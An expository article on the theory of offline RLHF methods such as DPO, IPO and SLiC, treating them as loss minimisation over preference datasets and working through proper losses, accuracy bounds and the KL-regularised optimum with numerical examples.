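# Offline RLHF as Loss Minimisation over a Preference Dataset: Theoretical Foundations

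## What does offline RLHF minimise, and on what data?

Offline reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also called direct alignment, is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed dataset of preferences between pairs of responses. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The methods are offline because the dataset is complete before training begins, so no new responses are sampled from the model during training. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are closely related methods.

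Each of these methods had its own motivating argument. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, set those arguments aside and treat offline RLHF as minimising a loss, which measures how badly a model's probabilities fit the recorded preferences. They study when the model that minimises this loss is a good one.

### A preference dataset

A record in a preference dataset has four parts: a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label ω, which is +1 if the judge preferred y and −1 if the judge preferred y′. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) builds such a dataset for machine translation and discusses a Chinese sentence about a man named Martelly, selected for Haiti's provisional electoral council for the fifth time in four years. The human translation is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." GPT-4's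 translation mentions a fifth selection and writes out the council's name. Let x be the request to translate the sentence, y GPT-4's translation and y′ the human one. If a judge prefers y because the human translation is too terse to follow, the record is (x, y, y′, +1).

Many papers drop the label and write the record as a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one, without changing the content. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this format as dominant.

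The older approach, two-stage RLHF, uses the same records in another way. Its first stage fits a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x, y). The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, the assumption that the probability η of preferring y to y′ is the logistic function of a difference between two scores:

η = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A score difference of 1 gives η ≈ 0.73, and adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change η. The second stage samples responses from the model being trained, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the model to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from a reference policy. A policy π(y|x) is a model's probability of giving response y to prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, usually fine-tuned on demonstrations.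 KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The policy therefore learns from scores on its own responses, but this requires a second large model and constant sampling. Offline RLHF needs neither, and learns only from responses collected before training starts.

### Where the records come from

Proofs about offline RLHF need a model of how the data arose. The usual model assumes n independent records, each generated by drawing a prompt x from a distribution D_x, then two responses y and y′ independently from a comparison distribution D_y(·|x), then a label that equals +1 with probability η(x, y, y′). Real datasets depart from this model at every step.

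Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, one of the most widely used open datasets, from 63,967 instructions in six public collections. They took every training prompt from two collections about truthfulness, 20,000 from logs of shared chatbot conversations, 10,000 each from two further sources, and a stratified sample from a sixth. The designers chose this mixture, so the prompt distribution D_x need not match the prompts that users will send. The proportions matter, since *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models on one prompt source of UltraFeedback at a time and found that each source gave the best results in at least one category of evaluation.

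The pairs are also not independent, because a prompt usually yields several of them. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, which give up to six pairs, and its 340,025 pairs come from fewer than 64,000 prompts. Two pairs that share a prompt, and often a response, carry less information than two independent records would.

Practice departs furthest from the theory in the second step, the draw of two responses. Rafailov and colleagues assume that both come from the fine-tuned model that serves as π_ref, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) makes the same assumption for its preference setting. Agarwal and colleagues do not fix D_y. Separating D_y from π_ref is useful even in an idealised setting, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) does so for IPO to study the effect of each. In UltraFeedback, D_y is a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down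 to small open ones, and four different models from the pool answer each prompt. Because two responses to one prompt never come from the same model, they are not independent draws from the mixture over the pool, though the dependence is slight. The distance between the pool and the model in training can be large. When a dataset's source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues partly remedy this by fitting π_ref to the preferred responses before running DPO, so that it at least resembles the data.

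The choice of models that generate the responses affects the result, even when the loss function is the same. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) collected responses from 30 models and trained with DPO on automatically selected pairs. Averaged over four benchmarks, the trained model gained 0.112 over its starting point with all 30 models in the pool, 0.017 with only the 15 largest, and 0.073 with only the 15 smallest.

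An older experiment, in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), points in the same direction. It used 64,000 human preferences over summaries written by several other models. When the team trained directly on these pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Training converged when they instead sampled pairs from their own fine-tuned model beforehand and labelled them with a ranking model trained on the same preferences. They suspected that the other models' summaries had caused the problem. But the second run changed the labeller as well as the responses, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The gap at the best checkpoint was also small. The ranking model preferred the trained model's summary to the human reference 82.9% of the time after direct training and 86.2% after training on the sampled pairs.

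Selecting responses by score also departs from independent sampling. For part of their experiments, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the best as preferred and the worst as dispreferred. Xu and colleagues did the same with three translations of each sentence: the human one, GPT-4's and their own model's. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* kept the best-scored response and paired it with a random lower-scored one. In each case the two responses in the dataset are not independent draws from any distribution, because whether a response is kept depends on how it compares with the others. Keeping only the best and worst also removes the middling responses from the data.

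*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats the preference label as random because the judge is chosen at random. There, η is the share of people who would prefer y to y′, and the label is the preference of one person drawn from that population. UltraFeedback does not draw a judge at random. GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects and sees all four responses to a prompt at once, so a response's score may depend on the other three. Whoever turns the scores into pairs labels the response with the higher total as preferred. When the same scores also pick the pair, as in the best-and-worst recipe, the selection determines the label, and the dataset does not record how close the two responses were.

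A bias among the judges, by contrast, is compatible with the assumed process. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses were longer on average in two human-labelled datasets. The average lengths of preferred and dispreferred responses were 79.6 and 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. If judges prefer longer responses, η reflects that preference, and a method that recovers η perfectly will recover the preference too.

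Much of the theory also assumes that η follows the BTL model. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes both BTL and independent responses. The loss view can be set up without BTL, which Agarwal and colleagues introduce only as a special case.

### The margin and the objective

Offline methods compare the policy with a base policy µ, which is either π_ref or the constant 1. For a record (x, y, y′, ω), define the margin

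v = log[π(y|x)/µ(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x)/µ(y′|x)].

The margin is positive when the policy favours y over y′ more than the base does. It depends on µ only through ratios, so multiplying µ(·|x) by any positive constant leaves v unchanged, and µ need not sum to one.

The choice of base µ can change the sign of the margin. As an invented example for the two translations, suppose the policy gives GPT-4's long version a log-probability of −20 and the short human one −14, while π_ref gives them −22 and −15. With µ = π_ref, the margin is (−20 + 22) − (−14 + 15) = 1, which means training has already moved the policy towards the preferred version. With µ = 1, the margin is −20 + 14 = −6, because a longer text nearly always has a lower probability than a shorter one and a constant base doesn't correct for this.

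Offline RLHF then chooses, from a policy class Π, the policy that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(ωᵢ · vᵢ),

the average over the dataset of a loss function ℓ applied to label times margin. The product ω·v is positive when policy and judge agree. Listing the same pair in the other order flips the sign of both factors and leaves the product alone, which is why the labelled format and the preferred-dispreferred format lead to the same objective. (Agarwal and colleagues print an extra minus sign inside ℓ when they first state the objective and omit it from their definition of the expected loss. The version without it is the one that fits the loss functions in use.)

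*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats this as binary classification, where the input is a pair of responses, the label is ω and the prediction is v. The ideal objective would count how often sign(v) disagrees with ω, but that count is discontinuous and hard to optimise. Practitioners therefore replace it with a smooth or at least convex function ℓ, for which decades of work on classifiers offer many candidates. Tang and colleagues require ℓ to slope downwards at zero. When µ = π_ref and training starts from π_ref, every margin is zero, so this slope makes the first step push each margin in the direction the judge chose.

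The named methods differ in ℓ, µ, and whether they add a term or constraint. In the table, z is ω·v and len(y) is the number of tokens (word pieces) in y.

| Method | Loss ℓ(z) | Base policy µ | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−βz)) | π_ref | none |
| IPO | (z − m)², with m = 1/(2τ) | π_ref | none |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − z) | 1 | cross-entropy on a target response |
| GPO | f(βz), f convex and decreasing at 0 | π_ref | none |
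| CPO | log(1 + e^(−βz)) | 1 | cross-entropy on the preferred response |
| R-DPO | log(1 + e^(−βz)) | π_ref · exp(−α·len(y)/β) | none |
| SimPO | log(1 + e^(γ−βz)), with length-normalised log-probabilities | 1 | none |

For the translation pair with ω = +1, DPO at β = 1 gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.31. If the judge had picked the other version, the loss would be 1.31. SLiC-HF with δ = 1 uses the margin of −6 and gives a loss of 1 − (−6) = 7.

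Papers write IPO's loss in different forms. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first write it with a label of 1 or 0 and a corresponding target margin of 1/τ or 0. Each record counts twice, once in each order, so it contributes ½[(v − 1/τ)² + v²], where v is the margin of the preferred response over the other. Completing the square gives (v − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, so the target margin is m = 1/(2τ). Tang and colleagues write (βv − 1)², which has the same minimiser when β = 2τ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (βv − ½)², where β is equivalent to τ. A value of β copied from one paper into another's formula can therefore be off by a factor of two.

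"SLiC" also refers to two different losses. Zhao and colleagues' loss has no reference policy in the margin and uses a cross-entropy term to keep the model near its starting point. The target of that term is a reference summary or the best-ranked sample. Later theory papers, including one by Tang and colleagues and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), use the name for a loss that divides the model's probabilities by those of π_ref and drops the cross-entropy term.

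Xu and colleagues used contrastive preference optimization (CPO) to train on their translations. CPO uses a constant base to save memory and computation. DPO must hold π_ref in memory and run it on every response, but with a constant base the two reference terms cancel. Tang and colleagues call the whole family with µ = π_ref generalized preference optimization (GPO), which includes DPO and IPO.

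R-DPO, Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO, adds α·(len(y_w) − len(y_l)) to the quantity inside DPO's logistic function, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. Since β·log(π/π_ref) + α·len(y) equals β·log(π/[π_ref · e^(−α·len(y)/β)]), this is equivalent to scaling π_ref down exponentially with response length. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, values in the range Park and colleagues tried on dialogue, every ten extra tokens divide π_ref by e. When the preferred response is longer, the quantity inside the logistic function starts higher, so the loss is already lower and training raises that response's probability less.

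SimPO resists this treatment. Meng and colleagues divide each log-probability by the length of its response, so their margin is log π(y|x)/len(y) − log π(y′|x)/len(y′). A base policy can add a response-dependent amount to log π, which is all that R-DPO needs. It cannot rescale log π by a response-dependent factor, and so no choice of µ reproduces the normalisation. The difference is not cosmetic. If GPT-4's translation has 25 tokens and the human one 10, the averages are −0.8 and −1.4, and the policy now favours the long version by 0.6 where the plain sum put it 6 behind. The offset γ is harmless, being part of ℓ. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly list SimPO as only partly covered by their analysis. (Their own tabulation also gives R-DPO's exponent the opposite sign, places γ outside the logistic function and writes IPO's target as τ. The entries above follow the original papers.)

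### Empirical loss, population loss and the policy class

Training lowers the empirical loss, the average of ℓ(ω·v) over the dataset. The theory is about the population loss, E[ℓ(ω·v)], which is the expected loss on a new example generated the same way as the data, with a prompt drawn from D_x, a pair of responses drawn from D_y, and a newly sampled label.

DPO's empirical loss can fall while its population loss rises. Suppose 80% of judges prefer y to y′, and the dataset holds three labels for the pair. All three favour y with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. In that case, at β = 1, the empirical loss on this pair is log(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the margin for y over y′. This loss falls from 0.31 at v = 1 to 0.007 at v = 5 and keeps falling as v grows. The population loss also includes the 20% of judges who prefer y′, so it is 0.8·log(1 + e^(−v)) + 0.2·log(1 + e^v), which rises from 0.51 to 1.01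 over the same range. Most datasets for language models have a single label per pair, so there is usually no disagreement within a pair, and only other pairs or limits on the policy can restrain the margin.

For a limited class of policies, the gap closes as data accumulate. Agarwal and colleagues assume that margins stay within a range [−R, R] and that the loss on any record is at most B. Standard results then put the population loss of the empirical minimiser within some ε_n of the best in the class. This ε_n is typically of order √(B·d/n), so four times the data halves it. Here d measures the size of the class, and is the logarithm of the number of policies if the class is finite. Because n counts independent records, in the worst case n for a dataset like UltraFeedback should be its 63,967 prompts, not its 340,025 pairs, which makes the bound about 2.3 times as large.

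The class Π need not contain every policy the network can represent. Agarwal and colleagues use this freedom to account for the added terms in the table. Suppose π̂ minimises the empirical loss plus α times a cross-entropy term that measures how poorly the policy predicts some target responses. A policy with a smaller empirical loss and no larger cross-entropy would have a smaller sum than π̂, which is impossible. So π̂ also minimises the empirical loss alone within the smaller class of policies whose cross-entropy is at most that of π̂. The formula for ε_n assumes that the class is fixed in advance, which is not quite true here because the cross-entropy bound depends on α and the data.

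Early stopping can be read the same way. If gradient descent takes a fixed number of steps of bounded length, the parameters stay within a certain distance of where they began, and the policies within that distance form a smaller class. The analogy is looser here because this argument does not show that the stopped policy minimises the loss over that class. Several of the results that Agarwal and colleagues cite for the correspondence also concern simpler problems, such as least-squares regression.

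A smaller class has a smaller d and keeps margins from growing without bound. It also weakens the guarantee, which then compares the trained policy only with the best policy in the class, and a much better one may lie outside it.

### From a small loss to good responses

Suppose training has succeeded and the population loss is close to the smallest the class allows. Users see responses sampled from π rather than margins, and relating the margins to those responses requires a further argument.

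Agarwal and colleagues give a simple reason to doubt that a small loss means good responses. If µ is constant and the policy orders every pair as most judges would, π(y|x) exceeds π(y′|x) whenever y is the better response. But the two probabilities may be almost equal, and the policy may still often produce the worst response. A large margin does not guarantee good responses either. If a policy gives y a probability of one in a million and y′ one in a billion, then with a constant base the margin is log 1000 ≈ 6.9, and the DPO loss at β = 1 is 0.001 when the judge prefers y. Yet the policy almost never produces y, and the loss on this pair does not depend on what it produces instead.

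## What does the loss recover from a single pair of responses?

The loss on a pair depends on the policy only through the margin v. To study one pair, we can therefore treat v as a free number and look for the value that minimises the loss. Fix a prompt x and two responses y and y′. The label is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, so the expected loss on the pair is

C(v) = η·ℓ(v) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−v).

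The population loss is the average of C over prompts and pairs, so any policy that attains the best margin on every pair minimises it. Such a policy may not exist.

### The best margin under three losses

For DPO's logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−βz)), the derivative of C is β·(σ(βv) − η). It is negative while σ(βv) is below η and positive afterwards, so the minimum lies where σ(βv) = η, which gives

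v = (1/β)·log(η/(1 − η)).

The logarithm is the log-odds of the judges' preference.

For IPO's squared loss, ℓ(z) = (z − m)², expanding C and completing the square gives

C(v) = (v − m(2η − 1))² + 4m²η(1 − η),

so the best margin is v = m(2η − 1).

SLiC's hinge loss is max(0, m − z), with m in place of the earlier δ. Between −m and m, C(v) equals m − (2η − 1)v, which decreases in v when η exceeds 1/2. Beyond m, the term for judges who prefer y is zero and the other term grows, so C rises. The best margin is therefore m for every η between 1/2 and 1 and, by symmetry, −m for every η between 0 and 1/2.

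With β = m = 1, the best margins are:

| η | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | unbounded | 1 | 1 or more |

A margin of v multiplies the ratio π(y|x)/π(y′|x) by e^v relative to the base policy. When three in four judges prefer y, the logistic loss triples that ratio, the squared loss multiplies it by 1.65 and the hinge loss by 2.72. The hinge loss gives the same margin whether 51% or 99% of judges prefer y, so it recovers the direction of the preference but not its strength.

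The scale parameters matter as much as the formulas. At β = 0.1 the logistic margin for η = 0.75 is 11 rather than 1.1, and the ratio grows by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Setting β = m = 1 also overstates the difference between DPO and IPO. Tang and colleagues expand a general loss to second order around a margin of zero and obtain a squared loss, whose target for the logistic loss is m = 2/β. With β = 1 and m = 2, the best margins for DPO and IPO are 0.201 and 0.200 at η = 0.55, 1.10 and 1.00 at η = 0.75, and 4.60 and 1.96 at η = 0.99. Once the scales match, the choice between DPO and IPO therefore matters little for pairs that split the judges almost evenly and a great deal for pairs on which they nearly agree.

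Only the logistic target grows without bound as η approaches 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that if judges always prefer y, the optimal policy gives y′ probability zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. In the formula above, 1/β multiplies a quantity that is infinite at η = 1, so no choice of β makes the margin finite. They also object to the logistic target's behaviour before that limit, where raising η from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the margin, more than the 2.20 added between 0.5 and 0.9. Under the squared loss, the same two increases add 0.18 and 0.80. A pair labelled only once looks like the case η = 1, because all its labels favour the same response.

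### Proper losses and the link function

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the loss is proper, meaning that the best margin for a pair is g(η), where the link function g depends only on the loss. For the logistic loss, g(η) is (1/β)·log(η/(1 − η)), and for the squared loss it is m(2η − 1).

The assumption comes from *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009), which starts from losses on probability estimates. Such a loss is proper if the true η minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other estimate does as well. A loss on margins qualifies if an invertible link turns it into a proper loss on probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues' wording omits invertibility, and the hinge loss almost satisfies that wording because its best margin is a function of η except when η is 0, 1/2 or 1. But a best margin of m could come from any η between 1/2 and 1, so it doesn't determine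 η.

The link of any differentiable loss follows from setting the derivative of C to zero. This gives η·ℓ′(v) = (1 − η)·ℓ′(−v), and therefore

η = ℓ′(−v) / (ℓ′(v) + ℓ′(−v)).

Reid and Williamson prove that a loss of this kind is proper only with this link, except possibly where ℓ′ is zero. For the squared loss, the formula gives η = (v + m)/(2m), so a margin of 0.5 from an IPO-trained policy with m = 1 means η = 0.75. Treating it as a DPO margin and applying the logistic function would give 0.62. A squared-loss margin outside [−m, m] corresponds to no probability. Shivani Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, moves such predictions to the nearest end of the range.

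The links also explain a toy experiment by Tang and colleagues, who trained policies over three responses on data in which y₁ always beat y₂ and y₃, and y₂ always beat y₃. With β = 1, the logistic loss, the exponential loss e^(−βz) and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^(βz))² made the policy put all its probability on y₁. The squared loss, the hinge loss and the truncated quadratic loss max(0, 1 − βz)² kept it closer to π_ref. Tang and colleagues attribute the split to how fast the tail of each loss decays, and the best margins give the same split. The Savage loss has the same best margin as the logistic loss, and the exponential loss has half that margin, so all three margins are unbounded when η = 1. The other three losses reach their minimum at a finite margin.

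A smoothed hinge loss shows how the information about η disappears. Reid and Williamson consider log(1 + e^(α(1−z)))/α, which is differentiable and has an invertible link. At α = 10, its best margins are 0.85 for η = 0.55, 1.07 for η = 0.75 and 1.21 for η = 0.9. As α grows, these margins all approach 1. (Reid and Williamson describe the family as approaching the hinge loss when α goes to zero, but the formula does so when α goes to infinity.) Near the limit, a small error in the margin produces a large error in the estimated η. The hinge loss can therefore be used to decide which response most judges prefer, but not to estimate what fraction of them prefer it.

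### The annotator model behind a loss

Inverting a link gives the preference probability as a function of the margin. With s(y) = log[π(y|x)/µ(y|x)], the margin is s(y) − s(y′). If a policy attains the best logistic margin on every pair, the annotators' preferences must satisfy η = σ(β(s(y) − s(y′))), which is the BTL model with scores β·s. For the squared loss, they must satisfy η = ½ + (s(y) − s(y′))/(2m), a linear model. Each loss therefore implies a model of the annotators, in the sense that a policy can attain the best margin on every pair only if the annotators follow that model.

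Agarwal and colleagues also derive the connection in the opposite direction, from the annotator to the loss. Suppose that labels follow an exponential family, a standard class of distributions, with

P(ω) = exp(ωv* − φ(v*)),

where v* is an unknown number for the pair and φ is a strictly convex function. Fitting v by maximum likelihood means minimising the negative log-likelihood, φ(v) − ωv. Its expected value is φ(v) − (2η − 1)v, because the mean of ω is 2η − 1. The derivative is zero when φ′(v) = 2η − 1, and strict convexity makes φ′ invertible, so

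v* = (φ′)⁻¹(2η − 1).

Each φ thus produces its own matching loss, and the inverse of φ′ gives the link.

For a label with only two values, however, the probabilities must add up to 1, and this fixes φ. The condition e^(v−φ) + e^(−v−φ) = 1 gives φ(v) = log(e^v + e^(−v)). The matching loss is then

log(e^v + e^(−v)) − ωv = log(1 + e^(−2ωv)),

which is the logistic loss at β = 2. Its minimiser is half the log-odds, or 0.55 at η = 0.75, so v here is half the BTL score difference. (Agarwal and colleagues set v equal to the full difference and lose the factor of 2 in the last step, which changes the scale but not the conclusion.)

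As a likelihood, the squared loss suits an annotator who rates how much better y is, rather than one who picks a winner. Taking φ(v) = v²/2 gives φ(v) − ωv = ½(v − ω)² − ½, which is half the squared loss with m = 1, up to a constant. But e^(ωv − v²/2) is not a distribution over two labels, because at v = 1 its values for ω = +1 and ω = −1 add up to 1.87. Up to a factor that does not depend on v, it is the density of a numerical rating ω with normally distributed noise around v. The squared loss still recovers 2η − 1 from binary labels because its minimiser depends only on their mean.

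For binary labels, Agarwal and colleagues pair the squared loss with the linear model η = (1 + R(y) − R(y′))/2, where R is a score. They consider this model less realistic than BTL. The linear model's weakness is that score differences cannot exceed 1. If y is 0.8 better than y′, and y′ is 0.8 better than a third response, the formula gives a probability of 1.3 that judges prefer y to the third response.

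An annotator model does not determine the loss uniquely. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes the usual method for learning rewards, which takes the negative log-probability of the observed label as the loss, and calls this loss "under-specified" until someone chooses a preference model. For the linear model, this method gives −log((1 + ωv)/2), not the squared loss. Both have their minimum at 2η − 1, but they penalise mistakes differently. If the judge prefers y and the margin is −1, the squared loss with m = 1 is 4 and the log-probability loss is infinite.

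### From excess loss to preference accuracy

When judges disagree, even the best margin leaves some loss. At η = 0.75 and β = 1, the minimum of C under the logistic loss is 0.56. The useful quantity is therefore the excess loss, which is the loss minus this minimum.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects DPO's excess loss to a measure called contextual preference accuracy. On a single pair, the accuracy is η if v is positive, 1 − η if v is negative and 1/2 if v is zero. Its average over prompts and pairs measures how often the sign of the margin matches a fresh label. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses almost the same measure to study DPO, IPO and SLiC together, counting an error whenever the margin is not positive for the preferred response.

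The highest accuracy on a pair is the larger of η and 1 − η, so even a perfect predictor agrees with only 75% of judges when η = 0.75. Any margin with the same sign as 2η − 1 attains this accuracy. The margin that minimises the logistic loss, log(η/(1 − η)), has this sign because it is positive exactly when η exceeds 1/2. So if the margin of each pair can vary freely, every minimiser of the population logistic loss also maximises accuracy, a property statisticians call Fisher consistency.

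Other losses are also Fisher consistent for accuracy, and Tang and colleagues state this for convex differentiable losses that slope downwards at zero. The derivative of C at v = 0 is (2η − 1)·ℓ′(0), which is negative when η > 1/2, so a convex C must have its minimum at some positive v. Such a loss need not be proper (the hinge loss is not), so Fisher consistency for accuracy is a weaker requirement than the one Agarwal and colleagues make.

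Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Wills and colleagues also give a bound for approximate minimisers:

accuracy lost ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic loss).

They present it as a standard result, and its proof is short. Let q = σ(βv) be the probability that the margin implies for y.

1. If the margin has the wrong sign, the accuracy lost on the pair is |2η − 1|, or twice the distance from η to 1/2. A wrong sign also means that q and η lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so this loss is at most 2|η − q|. If v = 0, the accuracy lost is |η − 1/2|, which satisfies the same bound.
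2. The excess logistic loss on the pair is η·log(η/q) + (1 − η)·log((1 − η)/(1 − q)). This is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability η and the other with probability q.
3. Pinsker's inequality bounds a difference in probabilities by a KL divergence. Here it says that |η − q| is at most √(KL/2). The accuracy lost on the pair is therefore at most 2·√(KL/2) = √2·√KL.
4. Averaging over pairs preserves the bound, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

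The bound can be close to exact. At η = 0.75, a margin just below zero has an excess loss of 0.131, which gives a bound of 0.51, and the accuracy actually lost is 0.50. But because of the square root, guaranteeing a small loss of accuracy requires a much smaller excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the lost accuracy is at most 0.14, and lowering that limit to 0.01 requires an excess loss of 0.00005.

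The same argument works for other losses. Shivani Agarwal calls a loss strongly proper when its excess is at least a fixed multiple of the squared error in the implied probability. For the squared loss with m = 1, the excess is exactly 4(η − q)², where q is now (v + 1)/2, so step 1 gives a lost accuracy of at most √(excess loss). The hinge loss has no probability estimate to use in step 1, but it has a linear bound. When η > 1/2 and v ≤ 0, C(v) is at least C(0), which exceeds the minimum by m(2η − 1). With m = 1, the lost accuracy is therefore at most the excess hinge loss. Minimising the hinge loss does not recover the strength of a preference, but a small excess is stronger evidence that the predicted direction is right than the same excess in the squared loss.

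None of these inequalities can be reversed. Suppose η = 0.75 on every pair and a policy has a margin of 0.001 in the majority's favour. Its accuracy is the highest possible, but its logistic loss is almost the same as an untrained policy's. The bound also measures excess loss against the best margin for each pair separately, and a single policy may be unable to achieve all of these margins at once.

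### Why accuracy is not response quality

When the base policy is π_ref, the accuracy measures how often training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with π_ref. It does not measure how often the trained policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

In the previous section's translation example, the short version led the long one by 7 in log-probability under π_ref and by 6 after training, which gives a margin of 1 towards the long version. If most judges prefer the long version, this margin has the right sign, and IPO's loss with m = 1 is exactly zero on a label that favours the long version. Yet the trained policy is still about 400 times more likely to produce the short version, down from about 1,100 times. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves for IPO that if π_ref favours the dispreferred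 response by more than m in log-probability, a policy with zero loss on the pair still ranks the two responses the wrong way round. Here m would have to exceed 7 to reverse the order. Under DPO at β = 1, the best margin exceeds 7 only if more than 99.9% of judges prefer the long version.

This outcome is not necessarily a fault, because the KL-regularised optimum is supposed to keep some of π_ref's preferences. With a constant base policy, a positive margin does mean that π(y|x) exceeds π(y′|x). The same bound on accuracy also holds, because its proof never uses µ, but the bias towards short responses returns.

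Wills and colleagues give another reason not to treat accuracy as quality, which is that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. Suppose π_ref gives y and y′ a probability of 0.10 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.02 and 0.01. The margin is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the accuracy on this pair is as high as it can be if most judges prefer y. But the trained policy produces some other response 97% of the time, up from 80% under π_ref.

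## When is the minimising policy a good one?

We need a standard against which to judge the policy that minimises an offline loss. Two-stage RLHF provides one, because its second stage explicitly maximises the average reward of the policy's responses minus β times the policy's KL divergence from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this objective, and under certain conditions the policy that minimises the DPO loss is exactly the one that maximises the objective.

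### The KL-regularised optimum

For a fixed prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The policy that maximises J is the KL-regularised optimum,

π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues include a short proof.

1. Dividing J by β and combining the logarithms gives J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y)·log[π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/π(y)].
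2. The numerator inside the logarithm equals Z·π_r(y), so J(π)/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π_r).
3. This KL divergence is zero when π = π_r and positive otherwise. J therefore reaches its maximum, β·log Z, at π_r, and any other policy falls short of it by β·KL(π ‖ π_r).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and π_ref gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 1, multiplying these probabilities by e², e and 1 gives 1.48, 0.82 and 0.50. The total is Z = 2.79, and dividing by it gives π_r = (0.53, 0.29, 0.18). The objective at π_r is log 2.79 ≈ 1.03. At π_ref it is 0.70. Always producing the best response has a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61, so the objective is 0.39.

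A good policy in this sense balances reward against closeness to π_ref, and β sets how much each counts. At β = 0.1, π_r gives the best response 99.99% of the probability. At β = 4, π_r is (0.27, 0.32, 0.41), so the worst response is still the most likely.

### DPO's change of variables

Two-stage RLHF first estimates r and then searches for π_r. Rafailov and colleagues reversed the formula for π_r to express the reward through the policy:

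r(y) = β·log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference r(y) − r(y′), which equals β times the margin v of π_r. If labels follow the BTL model, then η = σ(β·v). Replacing π_r with a trainable policy and taking the negative log-probability of each label gives the DPO loss, log(1 + e^(−βωv)).

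Fitting a policy instead of a reward model loses no generality. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the BTL preferences nor π_r, so only reward differences matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any set of reward differences there is a policy that represents it.

The best margin for a pair under the logistic loss is (1/β)·log(η/(1 − η)). With BTL labels this equals (r(y) − r(y′))/β, which is also the margin of π_r. So π_r attains the best margin on every pair, and no policy can have a smaller population loss. In the example, η is 0.73 for neighbouring responses and 0.88 for the best against the worst. The best margins at β = 1 are therefore 1, 1 and 2, and the policy (0.53, 0.29, 0.18) attains all three.

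For π_r to be the only minimiser, the data must also compare all the responses that π_ref can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show what happens otherwise, using three responses of which the data contain only two. If the data in the example compare only the first two responses, they fix the ratio of those responses' probabilities at 1.81 but do not constrain the probability of the third. The policies (0.64, 0.36, 0) and (0.006, 0.004, 0.99) then both minimise the loss.

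For any reward function r, the loss used to fit a BTL reward model equals the DPO loss of the corresponding policy π_r. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that if a best-fitting BTL reward exists, DPO and two-stage RLHF with that reward have the same optimal policy, whether or not the judges follow BTL. If they don't, the best-fitting reward only approximates their preferences, and a policy that is optimal for it may not be a good one.

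### Realizability

Agarwal and colleagues state the condition for a general loss and call it realizability. It requires the policy class Π to contain a policy π* whose margin minimises the expected loss for every prompt and pair. Such a policy minimises the population loss however often each prompt and pair appears in the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues use π* as the benchmark policy.

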